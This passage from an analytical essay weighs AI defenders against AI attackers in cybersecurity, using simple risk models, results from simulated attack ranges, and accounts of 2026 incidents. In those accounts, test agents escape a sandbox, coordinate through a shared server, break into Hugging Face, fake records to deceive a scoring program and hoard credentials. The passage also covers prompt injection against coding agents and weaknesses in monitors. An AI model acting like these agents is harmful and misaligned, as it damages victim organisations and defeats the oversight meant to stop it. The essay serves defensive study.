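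- It has the source code of its own programs, along with its settings and network plans. An outsider has to work these out from how the system behaves. The advantage disappears for open-source software, which anyone can read.
- It moves first. Its engineers can search for flaws for years and attack their own network as often as they like. The attacker, however, chooses when to strike and can study the finished defence.
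- It chooses the design, including which machines connect to each other and which stay off the internet. Many companies have inherited old equipment that limits this choice.
- It can legally buy computing power. This helps less against a misaligned AI that already runs in a large data centre.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used these advantages on its own research platform. Over two weeks, AISI staff had several AI models search a test version of the platform for misconfigured settings. They found and fixed several problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The staff could inspect and correct the settings directly, which an outsider cannot do.

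The defender still has to close every way in, which otto.barten and Martin call the "many-to-one" problem. They think it explains why attackers have often won. A simple model shows how much preparation the defender needs to overcome this problem.

### A system with 100 flaws

Suppose a hospital's network has 100 flaws, and any one of them would let an attacker in. The defender finds and removes each flaw with probability d. The attacker then finds each remaining flaw with probability 0.5. If the flaws are independent, the chance that the attacker gets in is:

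1 − (1 − 0.5(1 − d))^100

At d = 0.95, about five flaws remain and the attacker gets in about 92 per cent of the time. This falls to 39 per cent at d = 0.99 and about 5 per cent at d = 0.999. Removing 95 flaws out of 100 therefore barely protects the hospital, and most of the benefit comes from removing the last few. The seven systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge together repaired 68 per cent of the planted flaws, which in this model would leave the attacker almost certain to succeed.

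The model's results on attacker skill are more encouraging. At d = 0.999, even an attacker who finds every remaining flaw gets in less than 10 per cent of the time, because usually no flaws are left.

A weak defender can reach d = 0.999 by searching repeatedly. If a strong AI finds half of the remaining flaws in each search, it needs ten searches to remove 99.9 per cent of them. A weaker AI that finds only a fifth each time needs 31 searches, so it can match the stronger one if it has about three times the computing power or three times as long.

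### Flaws that the defender cannot see

This calculation assumes that every search gives the weaker AI a fresh chance of finding each flaw. In practice, an AI that doesn't understand a certain kind of flaw will miss it however many times it searches. Suppose the defender's AI cannot recognise two of the 100 flaws and removes the other 98. An attacker with a 50 per cent chance of finding each of the two will get in 75 per cent of the time.

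Without independence, the defender can also do much better than the formula suggests. If the attacker can find only 50 of the 100 flaws and the defender has already removed those 50, the risk is zero, even though the other 50 remain. The risk therefore depends on how much the flaws the defender removes overlap with those the attacker can find.

When an attacker can find a kind of flaw that the defender cannot, the defender has to remove the whole kind at once. Engineers can do this for memory errors, without finding each one, by writing the program in a language that prevents them or by proving that none remain. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends memory safety and containment because patching alone will not solve every problem, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*.

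Disconnecting a machine is cruder than a proof, but it also blocks kinds of network attack that nobody has thought to describe.

### Garfinkel and Dafoe on rising investment

AI makes it easier for both attackers and defenders to search for flaws. In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied which side benefits when both invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises their conclusion that, in computer security, extra investment tends to help the attacker when overall investment is low and the defender when it is high.

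In the hospital example, suppose both sides search equally hard, so that each finds any given flaw with probability f, independently of the other. The attacker can use a flaw that it finds and the defender misses, which happens with probability f(1 − f) for each flaw.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker finds, on average | Chance the attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |
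| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 50% | 25 | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

When neither side searches much, the attacker rarely finds a flaw. As both search more, the danger grows at first, because the defender has missed most of the flaws the attacker finds. The danger peaks when each side finds half of the flaws. After that, the defender has usually already removed the flaws the attacker finds.

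The defender reaches the bottom of the table only if the number of flaws is limited and new versions of the software do not add flaws faster than engineers remove them. The defender's tools must detect nearly every flaw, and the repairs must be installed on the machines. The defender must also spend the money. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* assumes that leading technology companies will do so, but not that others will. If an attacker can find half of the flaws in a regional hospital's network and the hospital removes 1 per cent of them, the hospital gets none of the benefit of high investment.

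The pattern does not apply to every technology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences across several military scenarios, and that some technologies, such as missiles, probably favour the attacker. It adds that a defender cannot count on having better AI once AI approaches the limit of what is possible in a field. The outcome then depends on whether the task itself favours attack or defence. Finding flaws in a fixed program may have such a limit, because nobody can find more flaws than the program contains. If both sides could find them all, the side that searched first would win.

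### Simulated attacks on networks

AISI tests AI attackers on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Its early ranges had no defenders, so they revealed little about defence. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

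Mythos Preview got further when AISI let it process more text, and it was still improving at the test's limit. Attackers can therefore also use computing power to make up for lower skill. But the test network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the test didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms.

By May, one model had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI still could not say how such models would perform against defended company networks.

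AISI's next published test, Zero Energy, came closer. AISI spent five months building the network with SpecterOps, an American security company, and did not plant any way in. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

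AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both OpenAI models had broken in every time they completed a run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

These results suggest that extra time and money can make up for a small gap in capability but not for a larger one. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The less capable GPT-6 Astra also succeeded, but its median run took 42.6 hours (nearly three times as long) and cost $429 (two and a half times as much). GPT-5.6 Sol, which was less capable still, did not get in at any budget AISI tried.

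Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar jump on tasks that used current commercial software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 per cent of the easy tasks, and GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent. On the medium tasks, the rate rose from 15 to 30 per cent.

Zero Energy is discouraging for defenders who rely on careful design and expert review. But the network had not faced models this capable before, and AISI's chief executive said the models overcame its defences the first time the institute tried them. A company with access to such a model could run the attack itself, fix the weaknesses the model exploited, and repeat. At $168 a run, daily attacks would cost about $61,000 a year.

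Nobody was monitoring the simulated network either. Software automatically looked for malicious activity on individual machines, but no person or AI was responding to incidents. An error in a router's settings also let the models reach internal systems from the start, and AISI had switched off one of the Windows protections for technical reasons. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A security team would have had about 15 hours to notice the median attack by GPT-6.2 Astra, but many organisations have nobody monitoring their networks.

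### AI attackers against AI defenders

In trials on 23 target systems, researchers had AI agents attack and defend the same machines under the same time limits. The defenders repaired flaws more often than the attackers broke in. But the researchers found no significant difference between the two sides when they counted only repairs that left the service running, or when they also required the defender to keep every attacker out.

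This shows why a count of repairs can overstate the defender's success. Switching off a hospital's records system would protect it, but the hospital needs it to keep working. The trials also gave the defender no head start, so they compared the skill of the two sides without measuring the advantage of preparation.

A defender can gain time through its choice of design. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), the chance of a breach depends on how quickly defenders detect an attack compared with how quickly the attacker overcomes each defence. This relative speed matters most when there are few defences.

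For example, an attacker might have to get past five layers of defence in turn, and the attack ends as soon as anyone detects it. If detection and attack are equally fast, the attacker has an even chance at each layer and gets through all five about 3 per cent of the time. An attacker that works twice as fast has a two-in-three chance at each layer and gets through all five 13 per cent of the time. Four more layers would bring the risk back below 3 per cent, provided that no single trick works on several of them.

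Defenders can also slow an attacker by limiting how fast data can leave the network, locking accounts after failed logins, or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms. An AI that can act a thousand times faster than a person therefore may not get to use all that speed.

Decoys use the defender's inside knowledge. A company can leave fake login details on its network and treat any attempt to use them as a sign of an intruder. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports a study by Horizon3, a security firm, in which 21 AI models fell for decoys 78.5 per cent of the time and human hackers 37 per cent. If an AI had a 78.5 per cent chance of falling for each of three decoys, independently of the others, it would avoid all three only about 1 per cent of the time. But an AI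 that learns to recognise one decoy will probably recognise the others too. Horizon3's chief executive says that well-placed decoys can make AI attackers obsolete, but accepts that a capable attacker may still see through them.

Ensign InfoSecurity, another firm quoted in the article, tested ten advanced models. All ten broke into its test system, but at least half struggled to steal login details and move between machines consistently. Zero Energy suggests that the newest models have overcome some of these difficulties.

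### Whether smaller models find the same flaws

A defender with a weaker model needs to know whether that model can find what an attacker's stronger model would find. iTnews reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, says researchers have shown that cheap open-weight models can reproduce many of Mythos Preview's discoveries. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model.

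Reproducing a discovery is usually easier than making one, because the researchers already know where the flaw is. A defender who doesn't know can partly make up for it with computing power, by running a small model on every part of a program. Suppose one of a program's 10,000 parts contains a flaw. A model that recognises the flaw 90 per cent of the time, but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound parts, will probably find it and also raise about 500 false alarms. If software can test each alarm by trying to break into a copy of the program, the defender can weed out the false ones with more computing power. Otherwise, the defender needs enough skilled people to check about 500 reports.

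GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws that earlier models had missed, which suggests that the models' findings only partly overlap. This result does not show whether the earlier models would have found those flaws with more searching or could never have recognised them.

In some tests of complete attacks, the gap between restricted and open-weight models is small. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes a test, first reported by WIRED, in which the evaluation company Vals ran AI models on two simulated company networks. An OpenAI model available only to approved users met about 81 per cent of the objectives, while DeepSeek, an open-weight Chinese model, met 73 per cent. In the harder scenario, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek met 21.

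An attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3 and one with the better OpenAI model cost $17 to $46, so one OpenAI attempt cost as much as roughly 6 to 23 DeepSeek attempts. The extra attempts would more than make up for DeepSeek's lower capability if it failed at random, but they would help much less if it kept failing at the same step.

The gap is much wider in other tests. British and American government institutes found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at turning known browser flaws into working attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. This gap could matter less for a weaker defender, because finding and fixing a flaw may take less skill than exploiting it.

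### How long a lead lasts

Anthropic and OpenAI give some of their strongest security models to selected defenders first. This head start lasts until attackers have an equally good model. For attackers with no other access to advanced AI, that happens at the latest when an open-weight model catches up.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the frontier on general ability in December 2026. The gap in hacking ability appears to be longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates six to seven months for a newer open-weight model.

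Repairing PHP took 83 days from the start of the audit to the release of the repaired versions. If the audit had begun on the day a new model appeared, a lead of 93 days would have left website owners only ten days to install the fix. A lead of four months would have left them between five and six weeks, and a lead of seven months about four months.

Many repairs take longer than PHP's. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by late May still had no known repair in November. For those flaws, most or all of a typical lead had passed while users had nothing to install.

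Defenders have much less time once a repair is released, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. After the PHP flaws became public on 21 October, the web security company Cloudflare saw attempted break-ins rise into the millions, according to The Straits Times. The NCSC had warned in 2025 that the time between discovering a flaw and building an attack that uses it had already fallen to days and could shrink to hours, as City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure* reports.

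If half of the websites that are still exposed install a fix each week, 91 per cent remain exposed after one day and 6 per cent after four weeks. Haigh now advises organisations to fix flaws in systems connected to the internet within hours. That is realistic for a browser that updates automatically, but much less so for a power station.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes how a rush of serious disclosures in October 2026 strained emergency response teams. He takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, because more people are trying to repair the internet. But he expects the number of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. This pattern would fit the dangerous middle stage in Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument, but it would also fit defenders falling behind permanently.

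The delay in open-weight models is a poor guide to a defender's lead over a rogue AI. The rogue AI might be the newest model, having escaped before its developer offered it to any defender. The lead would then be zero, or negative if the defenders were still using the previous model. But otto.barten and Martin suggest that a misaligned AI that expects its developer to shut it down might attack early, even with a poor chance of success. Defenders would then face a weaker opponent than one that could wait.

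### Chess at material odds

Chess is one way to measure how far an advantage in resources can make up for lower skill. A stronger player can give odds by starting the game without one of their pieces. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon won a match 5–1 against the chess program Komodo, which played without one of its knights.

Chess ratings give a rough estimate of the knight's worth. Komodo was rated about 900 points above Smerdon, who would normally expect to score less than one point in 100 games against an opponent that much stronger. He scored five points out of six, which corresponds to being about 280 points stronger than the opponent. The knight therefore made up for roughly 1,200 points of skill. The estimate is imprecise because the match had only six games and Komodo's rating came from games against other programs.

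A smaller advantage was not enough against the same program. In 2016 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, lost a match to Komodo 2.5–1.5 even though he was given a different advantage in each game, such as an extra pawn or several free moves at the start. Developers have since trained a version of another program, Leela Chess Zero, specifically to play without a knight, and it has beaten grandmasters in fast games. An extra knight was decisive in 2020, but it is no longer a reliable advantage against a program that has learned to exploit human mistakes, especially when the human has little time to think.

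Some of this carries over to network defence. More time helps the weaker side use its advantage. Chess players with an extra piece also try to trade off the remaining pieces, because a simpler position gives the opponent fewer chances to set traps. A power company does something similar when it disconnects machines that don't need the internet.

But a chess player can see the whole board and the opponent cannot invent new moves, so chess resembles the case in which the defender can recognise every kind of attack. The standard for success in chess is also far lower. Smerdon won his match comfortably while giving up one point in six, but a similar failure rate would be disastrous for a power grid.

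### A test that could settle the point

Researchers could use a network like Zero Energy to measure directly how far preparation and time make up for lower capability. They would give a weaker model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, the source code, control over the design and several months to find and repair flaws. A stronger model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, would then attack while the weaker one watched for intruders and responded. The network would have to keep running its normal services throughout, so that the defender could not win by switching everything off.

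The researchers would repeat the experiment with ten and then 100 times as much computing power for the defender. If the share of successful attacks kept falling towards zero, preparation and computing power could make up for that gap in capability. If it levelled off at, say, 40 per cent however long the defender searched, the attacker would be using flaws that the defender could not recognise. The researchers could then remove whole kinds of flaw, by using verified software or disconnecting machines, and see whether the remaining break-ins stopped.

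In such a test, sixty attacks in a row without a break-in would be good evidence that the true break-in rate is below 5 per cent. At $168 each, the attacks would cost about $10,000, but preparing the defence would cost much more. AISI has said it will build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, and Mathur reports that the next version of Zero Energy will have stronger isolation between parts of the network. Giving a weaker AI months to prepare the defence would go beyond these plans.

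No such experiment can include a superintelligence, but researchers could repeat it with wider gaps between the two models. If a defender one generation behind kept the rate of break-ins near zero and a defender three generations behind did almost as well, Carlsmith's hypothesis would hold only if a superintelligence differed from every stronger attacker tested. If the rate rose steeply with each generation the defender fell behind, defenders would need AI close to the attacker's level, however early they started.

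## What happened when AI agents broke into real systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into organisations that had not agreed to take part in a test. These incidents give some evidence of how defences perform on working networks. In the best documented case, OpenAI's agents left a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

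The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether AI can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran them on its own computers and could still switch them off, so they were misaligned but not rogue in Vermeer's sense. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol contributed less.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

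OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection. The agents could fetch software from a shared server. In May, during training, some of them began leaving notes for each other on this server, and later that month they used a flaw in it to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a company team noticed the notes and the internet access in late May. But the leaders who dealt with the next problem did not know how significant the notes were.

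OpenAI's August technical report describes two more chances to stop the agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The server crashed late on 4 July, and the next day responders discovered that the agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet just after midnight (UTC).

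Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. In June, the monitoring tool raised an alert and people correctly identified its cause, but they did not treat it as an emergency. A more intelligent monitor would have made little difference unless it had the authority to stop the test.

### The attack as Hugging Face saw it

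*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's timeline of about 17,600 actions between Thursday 9 July and Monday 13 July. The agents first gained a base on another cloud service and looked for ways in. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday they obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face's machines, and by 16:07 they were running their own commands there. Within another 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

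Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems.

Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised warnings, but nobody connected them or recognised how serious they were during the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Each probe looked minor by itself. In Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, Hugging Face explains that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful one. An AI system that sorts through security alerts eventually revealed the break-in by linking the separate signals, according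 to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

The security team cut the agents' network access on Monday 13 July. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

The defenders may also have been lucky. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for unknown reasons. Recorded actions fell from 7,677 on Saturday to 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday, so the attack was much smaller by the time the team cut the connection. A rogue AI with its own computers might have kept attacking at the same rate.

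The agents read five datasets that appeared to contain test problems and solutions, and copied private source code. Hugging Face found no changes to its public models and software. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the team still rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not tell leftover test code from real malicious software.

### How long OpenAI took to find out

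Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI, one of its customers, asked the next day whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual requests inside the company's own network, which the agents were now attacking. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI learned from this reply that it was probably responsible for the break-in.

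| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agents return to the internet, 8 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert, 19 July | 11 days 12 hours |
| Agents obtain Hugging Face's first secrets, 11 July | Last recorded action there, 13 July | 2 days 10 hours |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July | OpenAI starts stopping the tests, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The last delay, between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests, was the shortest. In that time, the agents still read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and took full control of a machine outside their sandbox. The following day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

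### The protections that OpenAI had switched off

OpenAI wanted to measure everything the models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products. It also left out the usual instructions to stay within bounds and the second AI model that reviews risky actions. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its normal instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

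OpenAI was not yet monitoring these agents' chains of thought, the notes a model writes to itself while it works on a problem. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The team could then have prevented the attack by stopping the test, but it did not stop the test after the alert in June. OpenAI also made these estimates after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

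Reading an agent's notes works well when the agent writes down what it intends to do, as these agents often did. But Wijk and colleagues report that the agents also did extensive research on how to edit or fake their own records, to deceive the program that scored the test. About 7 per cent of the records the investigators checked contained something fake, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its monitors read, and it found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. An attacker that did try to deceive them would be harder to catch with this kind of monitoring.

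Developers have to turn off some safeguards to measure how dangerous a model is without them. During these tests they depend more on the sandbox, and in July the sandbox failed because every agent could reach the same flawed server.

### What AI did for the defenders

After the attack, Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse records of more than 17,000 events. It reconstructed the timeline in hours and estimates that this would usually take days. The attacking agents had disguised much of their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The team found the rest by working out how the attacking agents had encoded them.

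Hugging Face's team first tried commercial models, including two of Anthropic's, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. The company advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one. GLM-5.2 was probably less capable than the models it was used to investigate, given how far open-weight models usually lag. It was still good enough for this work, in which the defenders had the attackers' records and did not have to outwit them in real time.

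Wijk and colleagues also relied on AI for much of their analysis, because they had about 1,300 very long records to examine and only six days at OpenAI's offices. They warn that the AI agents they used were often unreliable. Hugging Face inferred that the agents that broke in wanted to steal the test's answers, while Wijk and colleagues think those agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked.

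The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but believed that the program would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. The defenders contained the attack without knowing any of this. Unlike the participants in RAND's crisis exercise, they could act without knowing who was responsible.

### Whether ordinary security would have been enough

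The agents got into Hugging Face through flaws that nobody had reported, so installing patches promptly would not have kept them out. Once inside, they spread largely because of ordinary mistakes. noze lists an account with far too many permissions, a signing key that a compromised program could read, and a valid key to the company's private network. Fixing these would probably have confined the agents to a much smaller part of the system.

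Elastic, which sells security software, says its existing detection rules already watch for the kinds of behaviour involved. That may be true, but Hugging Face also had tools that produced warnings. Hugging Face lacked a quick way to combine weak signals and get a person to act on them. SANS recommends decoys for this reason, in an article summarising an analysis of the incident that the article's writer helped produce.

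OpenAI concludes that groups of agents can now successfully attack well-defended systems and may find any single mistake in a company's settings. It recommends several independent layers of defence and AI agents that continuously attack a company's own systems. These measures take a lot of work but are possible with current skills.

### Medicare, Gemini and other break-ins

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a database belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, after it hit an obstacle while looking for information for a task. The Straits Times' *Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach in August but told the Australian authorities only on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two weeks later.

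OpenAI took at least a month to notice and at least another ten days to report it. Faster monitoring, either at OpenAI or at the database, would have helped most. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET also argues that developers should use technical controls, not just instructions, to limit which systems an agent can enter and what it can do after a refusal. Such controls already exist for human users.

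After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic, Meta and Google reported that their own AI had broken into other organisations, according to The Straits Times. In many of these cases, the companies apparently learned only later that their AI had misbehaved, so faster monitoring might have limited the harm.

The newspaper describes an incident in which Google's Gemini got into one system by guessing a password and into two others with credentials that somebody had already published. Stronger passwords and cancelling credentials as soon as they leaked should have been enough to keep it out. Two-factor authentication might also have stopped it.

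Neither the Medicare case nor the Gemini case clearly required a defence beyond what defenders can already do. The attack on Hugging Face came closer, because the agents discovered new flaws and worked together in large numbers. The company's security team still stopped them with existing methods, but only after the agents had done a good deal of damage.

### Why the known cases may mislead

People only know about the break-ins that somebody detected. Suppose agents carry out 50 noisy break-ins and 50 quiet ones, and defenders notice 90 per cent of the noisy ones and 10 per cent of the quiet ones. The defenders will know of 45 noisy cases and five quiet ones, and may conclude that AI attackers are nearly always easy to spot, even though half of the attacks were quiet.

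The true number of incidents may be much larger. The Straits Times cites a September Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which advanced models had behaved problematically. Many of these may be minor, and the figure does not show how many involved a break-in.

The agents' goals also made the defenders' job easier. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. An AI trying to take control would have had reason to destroy backups, leave hidden ways to get back in, or wait for a better moment. But OpenAI found that some agents stopped their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. An agent with larger ambitions would need the same access and credentials, so a narrow goal such as passing a test does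 not guarantee that an agent will do little harm.

### Automatic shutdown at the laboratories

OpenAI has since extended its chain-of-thought monitoring and aims to cover every agent that can use tools. When the system detects something worrying, it should notify staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts go to people on call day and night. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

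Under this rule, responders would have paused the tests by about 13:03 UTC on 19 July, an hour after the alert and before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. Staff would also no longer need to be sure that something is wrong before stopping the tests. In June, that requirement let the agents continue.

OpenAI is building tools that would end a test if nobody responds. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the company eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. This would save time but would waste some work whenever the monitor was wrong. Stopping a test by mistake does far less harm than disconnecting a hospital, so a laboratory is a good place to use automatic shutdown.

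A shutdown system can only respond to what its monitor detects. Anthropic tested its monitor on 40 simulated attacks, giving it ten tries at detecting each one. According to Axios, the monitor caught eight attacks every time, missed 20 every time, and caught the other 12 only sometimes. Running the monitor more often would help with those 12 but probably not with the 20. Anthropic designed these attacks to test the monitor, so the results do not show how often it would miss an ordinary failure. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

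Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that blocks an agent's credentials and, according to the company, works even if the agent tries to get around it. This would stop an agent that depends on credentials from its owner. But the agents in July found other people's credentials on the internet, including 14 for Hugging Face, and an agent's owner cannot cancel those.

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation. These chips could stop an AI that had escaped from its developer, which a laboratory's own shutdown system cannot do. But the chips would need stronger protection against tampering, and countries would have to agree to use them.

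### The American guidance on rogue agents

On 20 October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance on incidents involving rogue AI agents. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that the guidance lists ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents. The agencies use "rogue" more loosely than Vermeer does, so the guidance is useful for the incidents organisations have actually faced, in which somebody could still switch the agent off.

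Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The guidance is voluntary, so it does not oblige developers to tell victims anything by a particular date. The events of the summer support Parnes's concern. Hugging Face had to begin its investigation without the agents' full records, which were on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI waited at least ten days after discovering the Medicare break-in to tell the Australian authorities.

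Without waiting for a law, organisations that run agents can name a person responsible for each agent and give people permission in advance to shut it down. The analysis that SANS summarises recommends both measures, but it leaves open who should be liable for damage and how soon a developer must disclose an incident.

Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the attack with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of control, whose author was convicted under that law. A commenter on his post replies that prosecutors could prove intent in the Morris case, but that OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness, which the law was not written to cover. If developers had to pay for the damage their agents caused, they would have a stronger reason to stop a test at the first alert.

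## Whether the defending AI can itself be trusted

A defending AI needs access to the systems it protects, and often to their passwords and keys. It can fail its owner in three ways: an attacker may take it over, an attacker may find a blind spot in it, or it may be misaligned and do its work badly on purpose.

### Attackers who take over the defender

A language model receives its user's request and the documents it works on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the documents' text. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in a document, which is called prompt injection. For example, if a hospital asks an AI agent to check a new program for flaws before installing it, the agent may follow instructions hidden in the program's files, using whatever access the hospital has given it.

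For AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026), Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf hid instructions in a free software library, then asked two popular programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to test the library's security. Without asking the user's permission, both agents ran a program that the researchers had planted. A real attacker could then have run commands on the user's machine.

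The researchers designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The two newer Claude models are better at reading code, but AI Now Institute reports that in some runs they detected something wrong with the planted files and ran the program anyway.

The Hacker News (2026) describes the demonstration's limits. The attack works only when the agent approves its own commands, a mode users had to choose at the time. The researchers stopped as soon as their program ran, and nobody has reported a criminal using the method. Claude Code had also caught a cruder attempt by the maintainer of another library. Milanov and Khlaaf say they repeated their attack successfully many times but do not give a success rate.

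The researchers told both companies about the attack, although it fell outside their formal rules for reporting flaws. A month later, Anthropic announced that it would make the self-approving mode the default for most customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) does not mention AI Now's study, but it gives results from tests that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm tried each of 72 prompt injections ten times. No attempt succeeded against three newer Claude models in this mode, while 5.83 per cent of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in the equivalent mode of Codex.

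The 720 failed attempts were 72 attacks repeated ten times each, so they are weaker evidence than 720 different attacks would be. If the 72 were a random sample of possible attacks, the result would still be compatible with about 4 per cent of possible attacks working. The firm also delivered its attacks through a web browser, whereas AI Now hid its instructions in a software library. The software developer Simon Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of the mode could stop a malicious package that looks like a routine step in testing a program (Willison, 2026).

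Asking a person to approve each command may be less safe than using an automatic check. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command during a programming session. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had less to lose than a hospital's engineers would because they were not working on their own systems. Even so, the result counts against any defence that relies on a tired engineer to approve commands.

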